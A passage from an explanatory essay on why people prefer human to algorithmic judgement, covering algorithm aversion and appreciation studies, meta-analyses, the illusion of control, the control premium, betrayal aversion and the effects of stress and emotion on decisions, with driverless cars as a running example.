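Dietvorst and colleagues' analysis suggested that participants rejected the model partly because they had lost confidence in it. This was only part of the explanation, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Earlier writers had suggested that people reject algorithms because they hope for a perfect forecast, which they think only a person could make. That can't be the main reason, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be perfect.

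Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from their mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a good reason to forgive a person's errors more readily than a fixed formula's, since the formula will keep making the same ones. But it didn't justify preferring a person in these studies, because participants got no feedback during the paid round and so had nothing to learn from.

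### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have cited these results as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no results, chose the algorithm more often than the human. In their own experiments, they found that people often give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, a tendency they call algorithm appreciation.

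In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged those people's guesses. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

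weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

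Logg and colleagues note that people generally do best when they give a single stranger's estimate as much weight as their own, a score of 0.5. An average of many estimates should get more weight. Both groups therefore gave the advice too little weight, and calling the source an algorithm partly corrected this.

The two teams' findings are compatible, because they put different questions to people. Logg's participants compared an algorithm with other people, whereas most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves, and people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement. Logg's participants also hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and they could move part of the way towards its estimate while keeping the final decision. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. (People are also more willing to use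 an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.)

Professionals who made forecasts regularly, including national security experts, relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Meehl's sceptical experts would have lost accuracy in the same way.

Whether people prefer a human to an algorithm also depends on the subject of the advice. *Trust in Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment in which people clicked equally often on adverts for financial advice from an algorithm and from a human, but clicked more often when dating advice came from a human. Yet Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting how attractive one person would find another. The results may differ because Logg's participants were predicting a stranger's taste,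 while the people who saw the dating adverts were thinking about their own love lives.

### How large the aversion is

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (effect size *d* = −0.21).

The measure *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is how widely individual responses spread around their average. Suppose people rate a financial adviser on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An effect of −0.21 would then mean that people rate an AI adviser about 0.3 points lower, on average, than a human one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about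 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

This is a small difference. It also doesn't mean that 21% of people refuse to use AI, because many of the results are ratings rather than choices, and a person may rate a machine lower and still use it.

Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management. They also found that the aversion had faded over time, especially in judgements of competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. More realistic studies found smaller effects. Anyone who relies on older laboratory experiments will therefore probably overestimate how much people dislike AI today.

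In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer AI only if they consider it more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. The table shows the average effect when the researchers split the tasks at the median rating for each condition. A positive *d* means that people preferred AI.

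| AI seen as more capable than humans | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | Yes | −0.40 |
| No | No | −0.70 |

The pattern held when the researchers removed outliers or the lower-quality studies. But it describes averages, and individual studies varied widely. Even for the top row, the researchers estimate that 80% of comparable studies would have effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find aversion. Knowing how emotional a task was did not help predict where people would prefer AI.

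According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a separate group of coders rated how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment each task needed. The participants may have seen the tasks differently, so the analysis can't show that these beliefs caused their preferences. The articles in the analysis also date from 2022 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about people who have since become used to chatbots.

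The two meta-analyses also contradict each other about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body. Qin and colleagues found that people liked physical robots more than disembodied algorithms, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). Both found that aversion depends heavily on the situation, which is better supported than either claim about robots.

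### The fear of being a special case

Patients often prefer a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even when AI is at least as accurate. MIT Sloan attributes this to patients' feeling that a diagnosis must account for their particular circumstances. Psychologists use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the worry that a machine will ignore what is special about one's own case.

Dietvorst's participants seem to have had a similar worry. They thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each American state individually. It probably also matters whether people are making the decision or are subject to it. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who considers sorting CVs an impersonal task that AI can do well, while the applicants consider it very personal.

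Whether the worry is reasonable depends on what the patient knows. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 10% of patients and doctors misdiagnose 15%. Suppose also that one patient in 20 has an unusual feature that the AI doesn't take into account, and that it misdiagnoses half of these patients. Its error rate for everyone else must then be about 8%. If doctors are equally accurate with both groups, patients who know they have the feature should choose a doctor, because that lowers their risk of a wrong diagnosis from 50% to 15%.

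Patients who don't know whether they have the feature have to estimate their chance of having it. The AI is the worse choice for them only if that chance is above about 17%, more than three times the average of 5%. A family history or an odd reaction to a previous treatment might justify an estimate that high. A general feeling of being different from other people doesn't, because almost everyone has that feeling and 95% of patients would be wrong to act on it.

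A doctor will do better than the AI on an unusual patient only if the unusual feature affects the diagnosis, the AI misses it, and the doctor notices it and weighs it correctly. Research on clinical prediction gives little reason to assume that the doctor will do both.

Some patients may want another person to recognise them as an individual. That wish doesn't depend on who makes fewer errors, so evidence about accuracy can't show it to be mistaken. But if a patient says they refuse the AI because it is inaccurate, researchers can test that claim.

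### How far a belief should move

People may also misjudge a machine because they are slow to change their minds about it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated AI assistant. The experimenters scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time when detecting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

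The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. They treated a participant's initial belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations, *n*. The larger *n* is, the more firmly the participant holds the belief. If *m* is the initial belief that the AI will be right, the first revision should be

change = (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

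where *f* is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get seven answers out of ten right. If it then makes a mistake, their estimate should change by (0 − 0.70) / 11, or −6.4 percentage points, to 63.6%, which equals seven right answers out of 11. On average, participants moved only 52% as far as the rule required, which in this example would be a drop of 3.3 points, to 66.7%.

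The figure of about half is uncertain. To estimate *n*, the researchers asked participants in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. People answer such questions imprecisely, and random errors in *n* would tend to make updating look slower than it was. The researchers got similar results, between 0.47 and 0.52, when they changed how they handled implausible answers, but that wouldn't remove the effect of random errors in the remaining answers.

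Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If their final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think people should start afresh with each new task. That standard is too strict, because participants were dealing with what seemed to be the same assistant, and success at one task can be some evidence of how well a system was built. The carry-over becomes an error if people keep relying on it after seeing how the system performs at the new task.

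People can update their beliefs slowly and still abandon an algorithm as quickly as Dietvorst found, because a small change in belief can reverse a choice. If someone thinks a machine is only slightly better than they are, a small drop in their opinion of it is enough to make them prefer their own judgment.

### Which reactions are mistakes

Losing more confidence in a machine than in oneself after the same error can be rational, because an error should change an estimate more when it is more surprising and when the estimate rests on less evidence. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 90% of the time and themselves 60% of the time, and each estimate is based on 10 past judgments. One error should lower their estimate of the machine by 8.2 percentage points and their estimate of themselves by 5.5. People usually have far more experience of their own abilities, and if their estimate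 of themselves is based on 50 judgments, it should fall by only 1.2 points.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, seeing the model's results made people's beliefs about it more accurate. Participants with no practice round estimated that 47% of its forecasts would be within five percentiles of the truth, while those who had watched it make 15 forecasts estimated 28%. The average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 implies that the true figure was about 18%. Someone who started with an estimate of 47%, and was as confident in it as if it came from ten observations, should have lowered it to about 29% after seeing 15 forecasts with an 18% success rate.

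People judged their own forecasts a little more leniently. Without practice, they expected 37% of their forecasts to be that close, and after seeing only their own results, they expected 27%. The true figure was about 14%, and the same calculation gives 23%. Participants who saw both sets of results still expected the model to do better on average, by 37% to 32%, yet most of them bet on themselves.

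That choice is the clearest mistake in these experiments, because the money depended only on accuracy, but not every participant made it. Dietvorst's figures imply that 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results in the first study did at least as well as the model on the 15 practice forecasts. Those forecasts gave them a little evidence for choosing themselves, but it shouldn't have outweighed the experimenters' statement that the model drew on hundreds of past students.

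Someone who knows nothing about driverless taxis can reasonably trust them much less if their first one brakes hard for no visible reason. A single crash should matter much less to a reader who knows Waymo's record. Waymo's published rate implies about 180 injury crashes over its 271 million miles, so one more would raise the rate by roughly half a percent, far too little to make the taxis look more dangerous than human drivers. To justify a larger loss of trust, the reader would need to know something else about the crash, such as that it happened in snow or after a software update.

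## The wish to stay in control and what people pay for it

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, many participants bet on themselves even though they expected the model to do better. A driver who won't let the car make a left turn may think they drive better than the computer. They may feel that a crash is less likely with their own hands on the wheel, even when nothing they do could affect the risk. Or they may just want to drive.

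Suppose a person succeeds at some task with probability *p* and a machine with probability *q*. The person overestimates their own skill by *e*, adds *i* for an influence over chance that they don't have, and values doing the task themselves as much as an extra *v* in the chance of success. They will keep the task if

*p* + *e* + *i* + *v* > *q*

If *p* is 0.90 and *q* is 0.95, a value of 0.06 for *e*, *i* or *v* alone is enough to make the person refuse the machine. The refusal looks the same in each case, but *e* and *i* are mistakes that better information could correct, while *v* is a preference. To measure *v*, an experimenter has to remove the other two.

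### Drivers' opinions of their own driving

The best-known evidence of overconfidence is about driving. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked people in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) report in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* that 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes rated themselves as more skilful than the median driver, and 88% and 77% rated themselves as safer.

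Svenson asked people for their rank, and only half of a group can be above its median, so at least 43 of every 100 Americans in his study were wrong about their skill. More of them could have been right if he had asked about the mean, because most drivers can be better than the mean. If nine drivers have no crashes and a tenth has ten, the mean is one crash each, and nine of the ten drivers have fewer.

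Koppel and colleagues repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On a scale like Svenson's, 91% rated themselves above the median for skill and 93% for safety. When the researchers added an option for exactly average, the figure fell to 78% for skill but only to 91% for safety. The skill ratings may partly reflect different ideas of what skill means. One driver may be proud of parking in tight spaces and another of never losing their temper, and each may be right by their own standard. This explains the safety ratings less well, since most people would agree that a safe driver is one who rarely crashes.

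These ratings show that many drivers are mistaken, but not which ones. They also compare drivers with each other, while someone deciding whether to use a driverless taxi needs to compare their own driving with the taxi's. Half of Koppel's participants placed themselves among the safest 30% of drivers, but even those who were right would not necessarily be safer than Waymo's cars.

### Lottery tickets and dice

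The psychologist Ellen Langer named the second motive in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defining the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective probability warrants. She predicted that people would feel too confident in games of chance that had features of games of skill, such as choice or competition.

In her most famous experiment, office workers bought one-dollar tickets for a lottery with a prize of about $50. Some chose their ticket, while others took the one they were handed. Shortly before the draw, the experimenters asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

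If the office workers had considered only their expected winnings, a price of $8.67 would imply that they thought they had a 16% chance of winning, when the true chance was about 2%. Few of them probably thought this. They may instead have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then watching it win, so the price isn't a good measure of how likely they thought they were to win.

Another of Langer's experiments comes closer to measuring belief. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, some participants got their lottery ticket in stages over several days, which involved them more, and others got it all at once. The experimenters then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the group that got the ticket in stages, 64% kept it, compared with 32% in the other group. The first group was also more confident that the original ticket would win.

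Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Langer's illusion of control. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate her findings and related ones in four experiments and failed in all four.

Dice provide a cleaner test than tickets, because a person who rolls a die has nothing to choose and little to regret. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) let participants pay to roll the dice that determined their earnings instead of watching the experimenter roll them. Of the participants in the main role, 91% would pay nothing. The paper cites an earlier study by Charness and Gneezy in which fewer than 10% of people would pay to roll a die themselves. People may still feel luckier when they roll, but apparently not enough for most of them to pay for it.

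Drivers have real influence over most of what happens to them on the road, so an illusion of control is hard to detect there. The clearest case would be a driver waiting at a red light who feels less likely to be hit from behind because they, rather than a computer, are holding the wheel.

### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured the preference for control itself by having people choose between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular quiz question correctly. The other paid $20 if an anonymous partner answered a different question correctly.

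Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) described the method in an earlier version of the paper. Before participants knew about the bets, they looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They could earn money by estimating honestly. When they later chose between the bets, they saw only their two estimates, not the questions.

A person's estimate of their chances should already include any overconfidence and any belief in their own luck. If someone gives herself a 50% chance and her partner a 60% chance, but still bets on herself, she gives up an expected $2 (10% of $20) by her own estimates. Neither *e* nor *i* can explain that choice.

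Going by their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The paper's 2012 version reports a smaller gap, with 56.3% expected and 59.9% observed. In that version, people with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves half the time, so participants did so 9.9 percentage points too often. Overconfidence accounts for about two thirds of this excess, and the wish for control accounts for the rest.

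Participants were less willing to bet on themselves when doing so would cost them more. When their two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, they almost always took the better bet. When the estimates were within 10 points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although their estimates favoured this in only 53.8% of cases.

Owens and colleagues estimated the average control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to stay in control, at $0.62 to $1.19, or 8% to 15% of average earnings from the bets. The lower figure assumes that people who never visibly gave up money for control had a premium of zero. On that assumption, 45 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse had no premium, 18 had a positive one, and six would have paid to avoid control. The 18 gave up about $3 on average. The average for the whole group is therefore a poor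 guide to what a typical person pays, because most people showed no clear sign of paying anything and a minority paid quite a lot.

Betting against their own estimates, 26 people chose themselves at least once, and 15 chose their partner at least once. Some of these choices were probably careless, but carelessness should produce both mistakes about equally often.

Participants in the experiment paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance. This isn't quite the same as paying for the final say over a decision, because they chose between the bets themselves and took the quiz whichever bet they chose.

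### Keeping the right to decide

Bartling and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the value of having the final say. One participant, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could pass it to another, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other usually better for the agent. That person also chose the project's chance of success and paid more for a higher chance. The principal stated the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent decide, without knowing what chance the agent had picked.

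In one of the games, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, while failure paid her 100. A 60% chance of success cost 36 points. If she kept the right and bought that chance, her average winnings would be

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

If the agent decided, he would pay for the chance of success. The principal would do as well on average as if she had kept control, even if he chose his own version and bought only a 40% chance, because 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 is also 136. A principal interested only in her average winnings would therefore hand over the decision once the chance reached 40%. If she demanded at least 60%, she would be treating a gamble worth 154 points on average as no better than keeping control and winning 136.

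A principal might also keep control because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns. To rule out these explanations, the experimenters later showed each principal the gambles that her own choices implied, in random order and without saying where they came from. For each gamble, she stated the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. If she had cared only about the money and the risk, she would have valued the two gambles from each game equally. On average, principals valued the gambles from handing over the decision 16.7% more than those from keeping control, which means they had required a better gamble before they would give up the decision.

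Overconfidence could hardly have affected this result, because principals bought a stated chance of success and needed no skill. The dice test checked for an illusion of control. Principals who would pay to roll the dice didn't value the right to decide more highly than others did.

The 16.7% figure compares sure payments. The difference in average winnings, which is closer to what Owens and colleagues measured, was 7.1%. Both experiments therefore suggest a price of roughly a tenth of the money at stake, although they calculate it differently. The preference was more widespread in this experiment, where 83% of the 69 principals placed a positive value on the right to decide.

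When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, principals valued the right to decide about twice as much. This suggests that the control premium grows with the stakes, rather than being a small fixed sum that stops mattering in serious decisions. But even the doubled payoffs were modest, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a 10% higher risk of death to drive themselves.

Principals also valued the right to decide more when the agent's interests were close to their own than when the interests conflicted. If this holds for machines, people could be reluctant to hand decisions even to a computer designed to serve only their interests.

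These results may not hold for computers, because the other party in both experiments was a person. Bartling and colleagues couldn't separate the pleasure of deciding from the dislike of being subject to someone else's decision. People who mainly dislike being subject to another person might mind a computer less, or more if they see it as a tool of the company that made it.

### How little control is enough

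In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied the wish for control with an algorithm instead of a human partner. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's, but some were allowed to adjust the model's forecasts. In one of the experiments, fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while about two thirds did when they could move each forecast by up to two percentile points. Allowing five or ten points made little further difference.

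Someone who thought they could correct the model's errors should have wanted as much room to adjust its forecasts as possible, since two points is too little to fix a bad one. People seem to have wanted some say in the result rather than the power to change it much. Giving them that say also did little harm to accuracy, because a two-point adjustment can make a forecast at most two points worse. People who rejected the model altogether made considerably larger errors.

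The same approach might work for the left turn. An override lets the driver stop the car halfway across the oncoming lane. A dial that lengthens the gap the car waits for by up to two seconds would give the driver a say without that danger, though it would cause some delay to the traffic behind. It might not satisfy drivers as well as small adjustments satisfied forecasters, who had no reason to fear for their lives.

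### What people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. They said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

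People were most willing to hand over tasks in travel (average 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing in mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Across all areas, 16% of answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount", so most people wanted to share the work. Opinions on personal finance were unusually divided, with 19% wanting the AI to do nothing and 17% wanting it to do everything.

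Trust was the best predictor of how much people wanted to hand over. With other factors held constant, people who rated their trust in the AI one point higher on a five-point scale scored 0.47 points higher on how much they wanted it to do. People who worried one point more that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling scored 0.08 points lower. Concern about privacy made no clear difference with the other factors held constant.

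These results suggest that people refuse mainly because they doubt the machine, and less because they value the activity. But "I trust it with this task" and "I want it to do this task" are nearly the same attitude, so a strong link between them doesn't show that one causes the other. In addition, the respondents were rating imaginary agents, and 62% already had a positive attitude towards AI.

Wheeler and colleagues report that many people who were open to using an agent wanted it to do the work but leave the last step to them, a preference they call bounded autonomy. One person who wanted help with scheduling said the AI should "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In the written answers, though, only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. Far more asked for help or collaboration (66%) or for the AI to do the task itself (48%), and some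 asked for both. People who didn't ask for a right of approval may still have taken it for granted.

### Harm from a device meant to protect

Some reluctance that looks like a wish for control has another cause. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found that people react more strongly to harm from something that was supposed to protect them than to the same harm from another source. In one experiment, participants chose between two cars with different air bags. With one air bag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the air bag would kill the driver. Most participants chose the car with the 2% risk.

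In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die with the first air bag and 101 with the second. People who choose the first accept 99 more deaths to avoid one caused by the device. Participants who chose between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, with no mention of the air bag causing deaths, preferred the lower one, so the people who chose the first air bag weren't confused by the arithmetic.

A passenger might have the same reaction to a driverless taxi that prevents many ordinary crashes but occasionally causes one that no sober driver would have caused. The passenger can reasonably be angrier about that crash and demand that the company explain it. But that anger is a poor basis for choosing a car beforehand, because dying in an ordinary crash is no better for the passenger than dying in one that feels like a betrayal.

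### When paying for control makes sense

Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through mistaken beliefs clearly makes people worse off, but giving it up because they prefer control may not. Someone who knows the odds and pays $2 to bet on herself may have got what she wanted. People also pay more for a window seat, and we don't consider that irrational.

Asking what a person would do if they accepted the figures can show whether their refusal rests on a belief or a preference. A driver who would then let the car drive has been relying on a belief, and should check it. If they would still rather drive, they have a preference, and more evidence about safety won't change their mind. In the 2012 results, overconfidence was responsible for about twice as many of the extra bets as the wish for control. If drivers are at all similar, accurate information would remove much of their reluctance,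 but not all.

A preference for control can also rest indirectly on a mistake. Someone may have come to enjoy driving because it makes them feel safe. If they learn that they are safer as a passenger, they may still enjoy driving, but the original basis for that enjoyment is gone, and they have some reason to ask whether it is still worth what they give up for it.

An average driver who drives 5,000 miles a year instead of taking a driverless taxi can expect about one additional injury crash every 65 years, at the rates in Waymo's comparison. If such a crash does harm equivalent to $100,000, the extra expected harm is about $1,550 a year. Someone who enjoys driving enough to pay $2,000 a year for it isn't making a mistake if they bear all of that harm themselves.

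Drivers on a public road don't bear all of the harm they cause. If half of it falls on other people, the driver's own share is only $775. Someone who values driving at $1,000 a year would then choose to drive, although the total harm of $1,550 exceeds the benefit and the people who bear the other half never agreed to it. For a similar reason, Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.

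A wish for control is much easier to defend when it harms no one else, as when someone plans their own holiday and misses the cheaper flight. People's preferences don't seem to follow this distinction. With other factors held constant, Wheeler and colleagues found no clear link between how much of a task respondents wanted to hand over and how strongly it affected the well-being of people they cared about.

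## What speed, stress and emotion do to human judgement

A wish to stay in control is easier to defend if the person will decide well when it matters. Critics of human judgement reply that people often have to make important decisions when they have only a second to act, or are frightened or furious. Speed, stress and emotion often occur together, but they are separate problems. A cook can be rushed but calm, and someone can stay angry with a neighbour for years.

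### What fits into a second and a half

In 2000, the psychologist Marc Green reviewed experiments on braking. He estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to press the pedal after a signal when they expect to brake, about 1.25 seconds when the brake lights of the car in front come on unexpectedly, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path.

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, the car needs roughly another two seconds and 14 metres to stop, so it will have stopped or hit something within about three and a half seconds. Moral choices take longer than that, even at a desk. In *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Starcke, Ludwig and Brand (2012) timed students as they answered written dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Calm students took 5.3 seconds on average,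 with the options spelled out for them.

In 1.5 seconds, a driver can only take an action they already have ready, usually braking. A driver who swerves to miss a child and hits a cyclist hasn't compared the two lives, so it would be odd to treat the swerve as an expression of the driver's values. But this argument applies only to emergencies. A driver waiting to turn left can let gaps in the traffic pass while deciding, limited only by the patience of the drivers behind.

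If a computer reacts a second sooner than a driver would, the car stops 14 metres earlier at this speed, which may be enough to avoid the collision. This requires no moral judgement from the machine. But the extra time is useful only if the machine recognises what it has detected. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

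### Stress and the prefrontal cortex

The best-understood effect of stress on thinking involves the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that keeps information in mind, suppresses inappropriate actions and detects errors. *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (Arnsten, 2009) explains how two chemical messengers, noradrenaline and dopamine, first support these functions and then disrupt them.

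In an alert, calm person, the brain releases moderate amounts of noradrenaline and dopamine. Noradrenaline binds most readily to alpha-2A receptors, which strengthens the firing of cells that hold information in mind. Dopamine quietens cells that respond to irrelevant information. Under stress, the amygdala, a region involved in fear, triggers the release of much more of both chemicals. The extra noradrenaline binds to other receptors that weaken the firing of the cells holding information in mind, and too much dopamine also suppresses it. Performance therefore follows an upside-down U, with too little of either chemical as harmful as too much. As the prefrontal cortex loses control, people's attention goes to whatever is loud, bright or moving, and they act from habit instead of planning.

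Much of the evidence comes from monkeys that had to remember for a few seconds where a cue had appeared. Loud noise made monkeys worse at this kind of task, and drugs that block the relevant receptors can prevent such effects in animals. Arnsten also cites a human study in which a beta blocker prevented stress from making people's thinking less flexible. Remembering a position is very different from deciding whom to endanger, but both require a person to keep facts in mind despite distractions.

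Arnsten reports that stress impairs complex, flexible thinking but can improve performance on simple or well-rehearsed tasks. Arnsten also reports that people who feel in control of the source of stress are often unimpaired, even if the control is an illusion. So the illusion of control, which may lead people to bet badly on dice, might help a driver think clearly on an icy road. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who has to take over from a failing machine, as in Bainbridge's plants, is especially likely to be impaired, because the emergency is outside their control and they are out of practice.

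*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, reports that stress impairs working memory and mental flexibility. The effect on actual decisions is smaller. Experiments on people show something less dramatic than Datta and Arnsten (2019) describe in *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, where they write that stress can rapidly take the prefrontal cortex "off-line".

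### How much worse stressed people decide

The psychologists Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand measured that effect in a 2016 meta-analysis. They combined 32 data sets, with 1,829 participants, from experiments that put some people under stress and then had everyone make decisions with uncertain outcomes. Stressed people chose worse or took more risks, but only slightly (*d* = 0.17). At that size, if you picked one stressed person and one calm person at random, the stressed one would do worse about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

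| Experiments included | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 |
| Tasks in which taking more risks led to worse results | 0.26 |
| Other tasks | 0.01 |
| Psychological stressors, such as giving a speech | 0.19 |
| Physical stressors, such as holding a hand in ice water | 0.09 (not significant) |

Stress therefore seems to make people chase rewards, which does harm only when that is a bad strategy. Starcke and Brand also found no significant differences in the effect by age, gender, strength of the hormonal response or time since the stress began. Results on gender vary between individual studies. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists some in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, some in which it made men more cautious, and some in which the sexes didn't differ. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* found that stress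 had no effect.

Laboratory stress is mild, and Arnsten points out that participants must be free to leave, which gives them the sense of control that protects thinking. The small average effects found in the laboratory probably understate what stress does to someone under fire, but nobody can tell from them by how much.

Stress may also do more harm when combined with time pressure. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether they could reach a target value within a weight limit. When the target was reachable, stress and time pressure together cut decision quality from 83% to 57%, not much better than guessing. The researchers hadn't planned to combine the two and were still trying to replicate the result. If the result holds up, it matters for driving, because drivers in frightening situations rarely have time to think.

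### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they have opposite effects on how people see risk. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people considered dangers more likely and preferred safer options, while angry people were more optimistic and more willing to gamble. They argued that this is because fearful people feel that events are uncertain and out of their control, while angry people feel certain and powerful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and colleagues had almost 1,000 Americans dwell on what made them either angry or afraid about terrorism. The angry group then gave lower estimates of future risks than the fearful group.

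Fear and anger also direct attention differently. Fear fixes it on the threat, so witnesses to an armed robbery often remember the gun better than the robber's face. Anger can draw it to rewards instead. In a 2010 eye-tracking study, Brett Ford, Maya Tamir and colleagues found that angry people looked more at rewarding pictures and frightened people looked more at threatening ones.

An angry driver may therefore underestimate the risk of overtaking, and a frightened one may stare at a lorry and miss a motorcycle. But fear can also be useful. Experiments link it to greater caution, though the link is modest and varies a good deal, and on ice too much caution is safer than too little.

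Emotions that have nothing to do with the facts of a case can also affect how people judge it morally. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* summarises experiments in which disgust made people judge immoral behaviour more harshly. Amusement made breaking a moral rule seem more acceptable, and "elevation", the warm feeling of witnessing goodness, made it seem less acceptable.

### Moral judgement under stress

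In *Does stress alter everyday moral decision-making?*, Starcke, Polzer and colleagues (2011) tested whether stress changes moral choices, expecting it to make people more selfish. They assigned 20 students to the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of causing stress. Each student gave a five-minute job application speech to an unfriendly panel in white coats, then counted down from 2,043 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. Another 20 students did similar tasks alone in an empty room.

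Everyone then answered 20 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a note after scratching a parked car in the dark. The stressed students gave the altruistic answer 49.5% of the time and the others 47.5%, not a significant difference. In the more emotional dilemmas, however, students whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more tended to choose more selfishly (*r* = −0.37).

This null result is weak evidence that stress has no effect. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has only about a one in three chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.5). The scoring is also debatable. In one dilemma, choosing to leave a suicidal partner with whom the participant is uncomfortable counts as selfish.

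In *Stress alters personal moral decision making*, Youssef, Dookeeram and colleagues (2012) put 65 students through the same stress test or a control condition, but gave them harsher dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. Psychologists call it utilitarian to sacrifice one person to save several. Stressed students made fewer utilitarian choices, but only in "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, where they would have to do the harm themselves.

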